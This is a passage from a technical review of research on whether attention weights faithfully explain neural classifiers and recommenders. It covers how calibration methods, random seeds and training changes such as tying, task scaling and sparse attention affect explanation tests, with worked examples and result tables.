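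Again, the results varied widely around the average. With SASRec on MovieLens-1M, attention scored 0.78, against 0.68 for a random choice and 0.97 for the most recent films. With BERT4Rec on the larger MovieLens-10M, attention scored highest of any method, but its lead was within the variation between runs. With BERT4Rec on short videos, attention scored 0.92, worse than the 1.10 for a random choice. Attention beat the random choice in six of the eight combinations.

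This experiment tests whether an explanation is useful more than whether it is faithful. A score above 1 means the recommender predicted better with less history, so its output must have changed. If a model recommends the wrong film because of an accidental click, a faithful explanation has to include the click, but keeping the click would preserve the mistake and lower the score.

In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) compared the fidelity of many explanation methods by removing items from users' histories, but none of the methods used attention weights. Their own method did best, partly because it tries several explanations for each user and keeps the one with the highest fidelity score.

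Their measures would nevertheless suit DeepICF. One is the recommended item's score after removal divided by its score before, which can saturate. When the logit falls by 1, this ratio is 0.98 if the original probability was 0.99, but 0.54 if it was 0.5. Another is whether the recommended item stays in the top 5, 10 or 20, and a third is its new rank. With these rank-based measures, an experimenter could remove the most attended film from a user's history and see whether the recommendation drops in the ranking, however confident the classifier was.

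## Experiments that recalibrate the classifier

Jain and Madhyastha retrained their recommender with class weights, which could change both the attention weights and the probabilities. Recalibrating a finished classifier separates these effects. Calibration might matter because it changes the attention weights, and therefore the heatmap, or it might change only the weights' score on a test and leave the heatmap the same.

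### Temperature scaling comes after attention

Temperature scaling divides the logit by T after pooling, so it does not change the attention weights, the input scores or the decision. This is also true of a transformer with many layers, since the division comes after the last layer.

Unlike temperature scaling, dividing the scores in the attention mechanism's own softmax by a number changes the attention weights and the logit computed from them. In "what a waste", halving the attention scores would lower the weight of "waste" from 0.8 to 0.59 and move the logit from −3.15 to −2.24.

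However, temperature scaling does change any test score measured in probabilities. Suppose that shuffling the attention weights lowers a classifier's logit by 1. From a probability of 0.99, this moves the probability by only 0.017 because of saturation. With T = 2, the probability starts at 0.909 and the same shuffle moves it by 0.051. The score has tripled, although the explanation is identical. The effect depends on the starting point:

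| Probability before scaling | Change when the logit falls by 1 | Probability with T = 2 | Change with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 0.122 |
| 0.9 | 0.132 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.909 | 0.051 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.019 |

Recalibrating a classifier with T = 2 will make its attention weights seem more reliable if it is mostly very confident, and less reliable if it is mostly uncertain.

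Other measures are less sensitive, or not sensitive at all. For a binary classifier:

| Measure | Effect of dividing the logit by T |
|---|---|
| Number of removals that flips the decision | None |
| Change in logit | Divided by T for every input |
| Ranking of inputs in one text by signed change in probability | None |
| Ranking of inputs in one text by absolute change in probability | Can change |

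The signed ranking stays the same because a higher logit gives a higher probability whatever T is. The absolute ranking can change when some removals raise the logit and others lower it. Suppose the logit is 2, removing word A lowers it to 1, and removing word B raises it to 3.3. With T = 1, the probability changes by 0.150 for A and 0.084 for B, so A ranks first. With T = 4, the changes are 0.060 and 0.073, so B ranks first. Jain and Wallace used absolute changes for leave-one-out, so recalibration could slightly change the correlations they measured between it and attention.

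### Leave-one-out in text classifiers

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) blamed poor leave-one-out explanations on the unreliable confidence of neural networks. They tried temperature scaling on text classifiers without attention, but it did not improve the explanations. This is expected for a binary task such as SST, because temperature scaling can't change how words rank by signed effect.

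Wallace and colleagues then replaced the probability with another measure of confidence, the share of similar training texts that belonged to the predicted class. They used the 75 training texts whose vectors were most similar to the test text's at each layer. Leave-one-out with this measure highlighted 3.7 words per SST sentence, compared with 5.8 for ordinary leave-one-out. The highlights matched human judgement better, but that is evidence only of plausibility. The method also replaces the original output layer with a comparison to training texts, so its explanations describe a modified classifier.

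*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examines recent language models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. One model gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered the probability by less than 0.01. Removing "minutes" lowered it most, followed by "droop" and then "glasses", which appeared in a remark that the patient wears glasses for reading.

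Delaunay attributes this to saturation, but saturation explains only why the drops were so small. The question had a yes-or-no answer, so ranking the words by the drop in logits, or after temperature scaling, would have given the same order. Redundancy explains the order better, since the description still contains strong signs of a stroke after any one word is removed.

Removing words in many combinations helped more. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that does this, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest when it measured effects in logits. When it measured them in probabilities, "ambulance" came second and "droop" fifth. Temperature scaling would divide all the logit-based scores by the same number, so their order would not change.

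Across 100 texts and six such models, though, neither probabilities nor logits gave clearly better explanations. Explanations based on each scale scored slightly higher when comprehensiveness was measured on that same scale, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Measuring in logits removes the dependence on temperature, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better explanation.

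### Calibrating image classifiers before explaining them

The first systematic experiment was on images. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, recalibrated five convolutional classifiers and compared their explanations before and after. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a fitted matrix and adds constants. Unlike temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration can change the predicted class. Both methods reduced the expected calibration error considerably:

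| Network and dataset | Before | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, food | 20.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 14.8% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| ResNet50, food | 8.0% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| EfficientNet, birds | 7.1% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The experiments tested four explanation methods on 2,500 images per dataset. Two were perturbation-based, meaning they alter the image repeatedly and use the resulting outputs. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that leave a high probability. Meaningful Perturbation (MP) searches for a small, smooth region whose removal lowers the probability most. The other two were plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

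In the deletion test, the perturbation-based methods improved after recalibration, especially MP, which was already the best. The gradient-based methods changed little. Scafarto and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT in early experiments but saw little effect, so they left these methods out of the full comparison.

The formula for the gradient shows why it is less sensitive. With several classes, the gradient of the predicted class's probability is

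$$\nabla p_c = \frac{p_c}{T}\Bigl(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Bigr)$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and the probabilities are those after scaling. Changing T changes how much each rival class contributes to the sum. With only two classes, the expression reduces to $\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{T}\nabla(z_c - z_o)$, where $o$ is the other class. T then affects only the number in front, so a heatmap rescaled from 0 to 1 is exactly the same before and after calibration. Integrated Gradients can still change, because it averages gradients over many versions of the image and T changes how much each version counts.

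MP is more sensitive because it balances the probability against fixed penalties. It chooses a mask $m$, with a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(m) + p_c(x \odot m)$$

The first term penalises removing a lot of the image, and the second penalises jagged masks. The third is the probability of the original class for the masked image. If that probability stays near 1, small changes to the mask barely lower it, and the penalties dominate the search. Recalibration changes this balance, much as adjusting λ and β would. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune MP's settings, and they suggest that calibration may substitute for tuning. So part of MP's improvement may have little to do with whether the probabilities are correct.

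The deletion test also depends on calibration. Scafarto and colleagues divided each curve by the image's initial probability to make the comparison fair, but this doesn't remove the effect. In the two-class example, lowering the logit by 1 from a probability of 0.99 leaves 98% of the initial probability without scaling and 94% with T = 2. Lowering it to −4.6 leaves 1% without scaling and 10% with T = 2. Recalibration therefore makes the curve fall faster at first and more slowly later.

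As a control, they deleted pixels in random order and got similar curves before and after calibration. This is reassuring, but the two opposite effects could have cancelled for random orders without cancelling for good ones. Scoring both heatmaps on the same version of the classifier would have been a cleaner test.

Their best evidence comes from varying the temperature on two networks. MP scored best in the deletion test at the temperature that calibrated the network, and worse at lower and higher temperatures. If less saturation were always better, the score should have kept improving as the temperature rose.

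None of these networks had an attention mechanism, and each had at least 100 classes. Scafarto and colleagues list attention-based explanations as a topic for future research.

### Calibration on altered inputs

A classifier calibrated on intact inputs may not be calibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods and removal tests use. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) studied this problem mathematically in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*.

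Let $S$ be the set of inputs left visible, $f_S$ the classifier's output when everything else is blanked out, and $Y$ the true label. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of $S$, written $v(S)$, as the amount by which seeing $S$ lowers the average loss, compared with seeing nothing. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Their first theorem splits this quantity into three parts:

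$$v(S) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S, Y) - \text{CE}(f_S)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The first term compares the true class frequencies with the output for a completely blank input. The second is the mutual information between the output and the true label. The third is the calibration error, the average divergence between how often each class is correct for a given output and the probabilities in that output.

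For example, suppose that half of all reviews are positive and the classifier gives a blank review a probability of 0.5, so the first term is 0. When it sees only the adjectives, it gives half of the reviews a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01, and it is right in 80% of each half. The mutual information is 0.193, but the calibration error is 0.429, so the predictive power of the adjectives is −0.236, and they appear to be less useful than a blank review. If the classifier gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the predictive power would be 0.193.

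Recalibration can also change the ranking of the inputs. Suppose the nouns give calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their predictive power is only 0.020, but they rank above the adjectives before recalibration. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated for every set of visible inputs, the first and third terms are zero and predictive power equals mutual information.

This theorem concerns averages over a whole dataset. A second one covers the explanation of a single prediction. If $\phi$ holds the importance scores of $d$ inputs and $\phi^*$ holds the scores that a perfectly calibrated classifier would give, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

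$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\max_S \text{CE}(f_S) + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Decker and colleagues conclude that poor calibration can at worst distort individual explanations, and that fixing it on intact inputs alone isn't enough. But the bound is too loose to support much. At 95% certainty, the second term is 4.9 even if the calibration error is zero. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left side can never exceed 4. An upper bound also shows only that any harm from miscalibration is limited, not that harm occurs, so the experiments are better evidence.

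### A temperature for each level of removal

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits several temperatures instead of one. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% of the input removed into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, blank out random parts of some validation examples, so that the removed share falls in that bin.
3. Fit the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those altered examples.
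4. Whenever an explanation method queries the classifier, check how much of the input is missing and divide the logits by the temperature for that bin.

They used 200 validation images and ten altered copies of each per bin. The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of removal, using the divergence from the theorem rather than ECE, when they replaced pixels with zeros:

| Image classifier | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
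|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped three of the classifiers but increased the vision transformer's error. It also increased the largest error in seven of eight experiments on tabular data. This can happen when a classifier is underconfident on intact inputs and overconfident on damaged ones. The fitted temperature T is then below 1, which worsens the overconfidence. With T = 0.8, for example, a confidence of 80% becomes 85%.

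ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the image changed slightly. For the vision transformer, the average change in LIME's explanations fell from 1.50 to 1.16. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), Shapley values agreed better with the regions that people considered important. The rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.17 for the vision transformer and from 0.16 to 0.24 for DenseNet. Stability and agreement with people are desirable, but they don't show that an explanation is faithful to the classifier.

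ReCalX changes only the logits, so it left the vision transformer's attention weights unchanged. Decker and colleagues didn't test those weights as explanations. Their results still matter for attention, because researchers judge it with removal tests, which rely on probabilities for damaged inputs. If those probabilities are badly calibrated, the error carries over into the test scores.

The error is less likely to affect which explanation scores better. If two explanations each remove ten words from the same text, ReCalX applies the same temperature to both results. In a binary classifier, the set of words whose removal lowered the predicted class's probability more still does so after recalibration. The ranking could change when results are averaged over many texts, because recalibration affects how much each text contributes to the average.

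Using different temperatures also changes what a removal test measures. Suppose the logit stays at 3 when half of the words are removed, and the fitted temperatures are 1 for intact texts and 3 for texts missing half their words. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73, although the classifier's output hasn't changed. This drop makes sense if the test is meant to measure how much the remaining words reveal about the *true* class. But a faithful explanation should show what the classifier's output depends on, and here the output didn't depend on the removed words.

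### Missingness bias

Blanking out parts of the input can also push a classifier towards one particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan. After they blacked out irrelevant patches, its answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. In a removal test, those patches would look like evidence of a tumour.

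They call this missingness bias, and measure it by the divergence between the class frequencies that the classifier predicts for altered inputs and for intact ones. If a classifier predicts a tumour in 50 of 100 intact scans but only 20 after masking, the bias is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} = 0.19$$

Temperature scaling can't reduce this bias because it never changes a predicted class, so the classifier would still predict 20 tumours. ReCalX can't reduce it either, since each of its temperatures also leaves the class unchanged.

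Sridhar and colleagues therefore fit a more flexible correction, MCal, which replaces the vector of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. For a binary classifier with a single logit, MCal multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. The added number can move predictions from "healthy" back to "tumour". They recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of removal. The classifier stays frozen, so its attention weights don't change.

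They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model on altered inputs did, but using a single correction for all levels of removal usually worked less well than retraining. They conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem in the output rather than a flaw in the model's internal representations.

It is less certain whether MCal improves explanations. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency after the correction, meaning the highest-ranked patches alone came closer to reproducing the original confidence. But MCal is trained to reproduce the classifier's original prediction from an altered input, even if that input no longer shows the tumour. This should improve the sufficiency of almost any set of patches, including a poorly chosen one.

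In the same experiment, removing the highest-ranked patches had less effect after the correction. Sridhar and colleagues count this as greater robustness, but by the usual definition of comprehensiveness, it makes the explanation worse. Together, the two results suggest that the corrected classifier changes its original answer less, but they don't show that LIME or SHAP identified the important patches more accurately.

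### Methods that change training

Calibration can affect the attention weights themselves if developers improve it during training. Three common methods do this:

- Label smoothing replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme ones, such as 0.05 and 0.95.
- Mixup trains on blends of two examples, with labels blended in the same proportion.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples whose correct class already has a high probability.

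The effect of label smoothing on attention follows from the rate at which the logit changes with an attention score, $a_i(s_i - z)$. The slope of the training loss with respect to the logit is $p - y$, where $y$ is the target, so its slope with respect to the attention score $e_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p - y)\,a_i\,(s_i - z)$$

If a positive review has a predicted probability of 0.97 and a target of 1, $p - y$ is −0.03, and training keeps raising the attention scores of inputs that favour "positive" more strongly than the current logit does. If label smoothing lowers the target to 0.95, $p - y$ is +0.02, and training lowers those scores. Label smoothing can therefore stop attention from concentrating further on the strongest words, or even make it less concentrated. This doesn't show whether the resulting weights are more faithful, because the input scores and the encoder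 change too.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) confirms that label smoothing does more than rescale a network's output. Label smoothing reduced calibration error without temperature scaling, but it also changed the network's internal vectors. In a translation experiment, it improved translation quality, and temperature scaling of a network trained without label smoothing could not reproduce the improvement.

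For calibration alone, label smoothing seems to have no advantage over temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that label smoothing shifts a model's confidence in much the same way, but without fitting the shift to the data. The paper recommends training without label smoothing and recalibrating afterwards. A developer who does this gets calibrated probabilities without changing the attention weights.

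Other researchers have used explanations to improve calibration. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) multiplies a text classifier's attention weights by their gradients during training and uses the results to update the model. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) does not change the classifier but trains a second model to predict from the explanation whether the classifier's answer is correct. An explanation can help with calibration without being faithful, as long as it tends to look different when the classifier is wrong.

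### Attention weights after recalibration

A limited search found no study that recalibrates an attention-based classifier and then retests its attention weights as explanations. Jain and Madhyastha's class-weighted recommender comes closest, but it involved retraining and probably made calibration worse.

*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) provides related evidence by comparing methods that adjust a trained slide classifier to new data while it is in use. Changes in the explanations were only weakly associated with changes in calibration error, and the worst calibration failures came from methods whose explanations remained stable. A stable heatmap is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are still calibrated. The benchmark measures stability, though, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps were faithful before or after the adjustment.

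The missing study would need very little new work for temperature scaling, because anyone who has saved the logits from a permutation or removal test can recompute every probability for any T. This doesn't work for label smoothing, mixup or focal loss, because each produces a new classifier with its own attention weights. Retraining changes attention weights even when the training method stays the same, so an experimenter would first have to measure how much they vary between training runs.

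## Experiments that retrain the classifier

A random seed fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Classifiers that differ only in their seed are usually about equally accurate, but their attention weights can differ a lot. Anyone who claims that a new training method improves attention has to compare the improvement with this variation between seeds.

### Different seeds, different weights

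Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each classifier with ten random seeds. They used LSTM and convolutional encoders on six of Jain and Wallace's seven binary text tasks, leaving out 20 Newsgroups. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two sentiment classifiers gave the same correct answer with high confidence but highlighted completely different words.

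They compared the fifth of each text's words that got the most attention. If two classifiers select the sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard distance between the sets is

$$J = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This distance makes the lists look more different than counting their shared words would. If two classifiers each select six words and have four in common, the distance is 1 − 4/8, or 50%, although they share two thirds of their words. If the reported 40 to 60% is a Jaccard distance, as seems likely, any two classifiers shared 57 to 75% of their top words. Two random selections of a fifth of the words would share only 20% on average, a distance of about 89%. The weights are therefore unstable, but the classifiers share far more top words than they would by chance.

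Attention was among the most stable on SST and the least stable on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw the same contrast when they trained their LSTM classifier with eight random seeds. Attention on SST hardly changed, while attention in summaries of patients without diabetes was close to arbitrary. Moving attention among the words of such a summary barely changes the logit, so training does little to favor one word over another. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for these summaries are less impressive if retraining alone produces large differences.

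Whether attention on SST is stable between seeds depends on the encoder. In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a simple recurrent network instead of an LSTM, and its attention varied widely.

The starting values can even determine whether training produces unequal attention weights. In *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), one common type of attention always settled on equal weights when training began from the software's default values. Drawing the starting values from a wider distribution prevented this.

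The film recommender was about as unstable as the text classifiers. Jain and Madhyastha trained it with ten seeds and compared, across seeds, the 10% of each user's past films that got the most attention. For confident positive predictions, the Jaccard index (1 minus the Jaccard distance) averaged about 0.5. For a user with 20 past films, the top 10% is two films, so the index can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. An explanation such as "because you watched #1254" depends on the single top film, and the index doesn't show how often that film changed. Jain and Madhyastha also linked instability to poor calibration, but they report no comparison between seeds for their class-weighted version, so they have no evidence that changing the calibration would change the stability.

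### Unstable explanations can be faithful

Madhyastha and Jain argue that the factors behind a decision should stay roughly the same whatever the seed. That is a reasonable wish for a classifier, but it isn't a test of an explanation. Two classifiers can reach the same decision in different ways, and a faithful explanation of each would then have to be different. Suppose two classifiers with non-contextual encoders read the invented review "dull lifeless film":

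| Word | Weight in A | Input score in A | Weight in B | Input score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.7 | −3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| lifeless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | −3 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Classifiers A and B both have a logit of −2 and give the review a probability of 0.12 of being positive. Deleting "dull" raises A's logit to 0.33 and flips its decision, but lowers B's logit to −2.22. Deleting "lifeless" flips B's decision and lowers A's logit. Each heatmap therefore correctly highlights a different word as the most important for its classifier.

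Madhyastha and Jain's other results fit this account. Gradient and LIME explanations also varied between seeds, and on SST and Diabetes the variation in gradients closely followed the variation in attention. If the explanations from all three methods change after retraining, the networks themselves have probably changed. The evidence from LIME is weaker, because LIME uses randomly altered copies of each text, so its explanations can vary even for a single classifier.

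Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either. A method that always highlights the longest word in a text would give the same explanation for every seed, but that explanation would contain no information about any of the classifiers.

Instability across retraining undermines conclusions that go beyond one trained classifier. If a pathologist is looking for new signs of disease in a heatmap, a region that only one of ten equally accurate classifiers highlights is poor evidence about the tissue. If a company retrains its recommender every week, a user may get a new reason for the same recommendation even though their history hasn't changed. A developer who compares heatmaps before and after an update needs to know how much a new random seed alone would have changed them. Instability doesn't matter to someone looking for the cause of one mistake by a deployed classifier, since only that classifier's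 weights are relevant.

### Training for stability

Madhyastha and Jain average the network's parameters during training. They update a running average after every batch of examples and resume training from it after each pass through the data. A variant updates the average only after unusually large steps. Both methods make different random seeds less likely to produce very different networks.

Averaging reduced the spread in accuracy between seeds by a mean of 72%. It also reduced the differences in attention, by about 60% in one of Madhyastha and Jain's comparisons, and the differences in gradient and LIME explanations. Accuracy usually stayed the same or rose slightly, though the convolutional classifier for diabetes dropped from 87.4% to 85.9%. Averaging therefore makes attention more useful for purposes that require stable explanations. Madhyastha and Jain tested only stability, however,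 so the averaged networks' attention may be no more faithful than before.

Other researchers train the classifier to cope with disturbed attention. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, use adversarial training, which exposes a network to the small changes that harm it most. At each step, they compute how the loss $L$ responds to the attention scores $e$, and shift the scores by a fixed amount ε in the worst direction:

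$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_e L$$

The classifier must then learn to answer correctly with both the original attention scores $e$ and the shifted scores $e + r$. With a linear output, $g_i = (p-y)\,a_i\,(s_i - z)$, so in a positive review the shift moves attention towards words whose score $s_i$ is below the current logit $z$.

Their measure of success was the correlation between attention weights and gradients. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves rather than their order, so a few large weights count for more than they do in Kendall's τ. The best results came from a variant that builds the shift from differences between the words' attention scores:

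| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random shifts | Adversarial shifts | Adversarial, from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDb | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| AG News | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.891 |

The F1 score on SST also rose, from 79.3 to 82.2. Random shifts raised it almost as much, to 81.9, but lowered the correlation, so a better classifier doesn't necessarily have attention that agrees more with gradients.

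Kitada and Iyatomi tested the explanations only by their correlation with gradients, so Neely and colleagues' objection to such tests applies here. The correlation may also have risen simply because adversarial training concentrated attention on a few words. The attention weight is a factor in each word's gradient, so this would concentrate the gradients on the same words.

Hu and colleagues' method, SEAT (short for "stable and explainable attention"), replaces the ordinary weights $a$ with new weights $\tilde a$ that minimise a sum of three terms:

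$$D_1\bigl(p(\tilde a), p(a)\bigr) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{top-}k}(a, \tilde a) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D_2\bigl(p(\tilde a), p(\tilde a + \delta)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to the original ones. The second favours weights that give the most attention to the same words as before. The third penalises weights for which some small shift δ would change the output.

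Hu and colleagues compared SEAT with ordinary and adversarially trained attention. SEAT's weights varied less between random seeds and changed little when the researchers added noise to the word vectors. The researchers also replaced words with close synonyms. When "This film is just plain horrible" became "This movie is just plain terrible", a classifier with ordinary attention switched from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. With SEAT, the prediction stayed negative at 98.9% and the weights hardly changed.

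Keeping the right answer improves the classifier, but keeping the same explanation isn't always desirable. When the ordinary classifier changed its prediction for the review, its computation had changed, and a faithful explanation should have reflected that. SEAT also takes its top words from ordinary attention, so if those are the wrong words, it tends to preserve the error.

The third term, which favors stability, has another problem. In Hu and colleagues' definition, only the attention weights change, while the vectors and the linear output layer stay fixed. A shift $\delta$ in the weights changes the logit by $w \cdot \sum_i \delta_i h_i$, which doesn't depend on the new weights $\tilde a$. The new weights can therefore reduce the change in probability only by moving the logit to a flatter part of the logistic function. On its own, the third term pushes predictions toward 0 or 1, and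 only the first term, which keeps them near the original predictions, limits this.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

By contrast, Tutek and Šnajder count it in favour of attention if shuffling the attention weights ruins the classifier's predictions, because this leaves fewer alternative explanations. They attribute the trouble with LSTM classifiers to training, which does not encourage a word's vector to keep information about that word.

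They tried two extra training objectives. The first, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each word's vector before the LSTM, $x_i$, and its vector afterwards, $h_i$:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. The second hides 15% of the words and trains the network to predict them from the rest of the text. The table shows F1, in percent, and the number of points lost when they shuffled the attention weights:

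| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Loss | F1 with tying | Loss | F1 with word prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

The classifiers remained nearly as accurate but depended much more on their attention weights. Saturation can't explain the difference, because F1 depends on decisions rather than changes in probability. Simply attaching the original word vector to the LSTM's output had little effect on SST, where the F1 loss was 4.7 points.

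Tutek and Šnajder also turned each word's input score into a probability. In the ordinary classifier for AG News, this probability averaged 0.887 over the words of correctly classified texts. Almost any word would have produced the same decision, because the LSTM had spread the answer across the whole text. With tying, the average fell to 0.615, and the probabilities for neutral words were closer to 0.5.

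A preliminary experiment added more LSTM layers. Shuffling the attention weights of a three-layer classifier trained without the extra objectives lowered performance by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDb. With tying, shuffling still lowered it by 13.9 and 21.3 points. The attention weights of deep recurrent classifiers may therefore matter even less than those of the single-layer classifiers used in most of these studies.

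The results show that tying makes the weights matter to the classifier's decisions, and that each vector keeps more information about its word. A faithful heatmap would need both, but Tutek and Šnajder never deleted words to check whether the heatmaps were faithful. Part of their definition of a faithful weight is actually plausibility, meaning that the weight falls on words a human reader would consider relevant.

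Rather than changing the training objective, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, add a second number to the pooling step. Their method, task scaling, learns a score $u_i$ for each word in the vocabulary that is the same in every context, and pools the vectors as

$$h = \sum_i a_i u_i h_i$$

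They did delete words, in five of Jain and Wallace's datasets and with five encoders, including an LSTM and BERT. The table gives average results for the simplest version of the method, with the same attention formula as Jain and Wallace's main classifier:

| Ranking | Words deleted before the decision flips, ordinary | With task scaling | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word, ordinary | With task scaling |
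|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 44% | 39% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Attention × gradient | 32% | 17% | 11.7% | 14.0% |

On both tests, task scaling improved the ranking based on attention multiplied by its gradient. In the anaemia summaries, which average about 2,200 words, it cut the number of deletions needed to flip a decision from 220 to 44. With task scaling, ranking by the weights alone did better on one test and worse on the other.

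The formula suggests that this happens because task scaling moves some of the information about a word's importance out of the attention weight. With a linear output, the gradient of the logit with respect to $a_i$ is $u_i(w \cdot h_i)$, which includes the new score $u_i$, but a heatmap of $a_i$ omits it. The score can even be negative, which reverses a word's effect. A developer who adds task scaling but still displays only the attention weights therefore gains little.

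### Concentrating attention on fewer words

A heatmap with three highlighted words is easier to read than one with thirty, so some researchers replace the softmax with a function that sets most weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax returns the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are closest to the attention scores. For attention scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, the softmax gives weights of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

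Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three binary tasks. They calculated Kendall's τ between attention and two targets, the gradients of the words and the gradients of the vectors that attention pools. For LSTM classifiers, the averages were:

| Dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
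| IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Sparse attention ranked the vectors by importance almost perfectly, partly because a vector with a weight of zero cannot affect the output. But it did not consistently rank the words better. On SST, the correlation with word gradients rose, while the one with leave-one-out stayed almost the same (0.35 and 0.34). On IMDb, both correlations fell, and they kept falling as Meister and colleagues made attention sparser.

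The likely cause is again the contextual encoder. Each vector in the LSTM depended on many words, whether attention was sparse or not, so attending to only a few vectors did not narrow the explanation to a few words. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparsity even encourages the network to spread information more widely. However, one of their results suggests the opposite. They report that a word-importance measure became less evenly spread as the sparsity setting rose, with a correlation of −0.94 on IMDb, yet they interpret the negative sign as a wider spread. They also cite a study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help to explain decisions. The evidence supports their modest conclusion that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without testing it.

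Developers can also train a classifier to attend to words that people have marked. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM classifier to recognise how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", the relation is positive and annotators marked "respect" as the reason. The researchers added a training penalty for attention that diverged from an equal split of all the weight among the marked words. This improved performance by 4 to 8 points, and a small number of marked sentences was enough for half of the gain.

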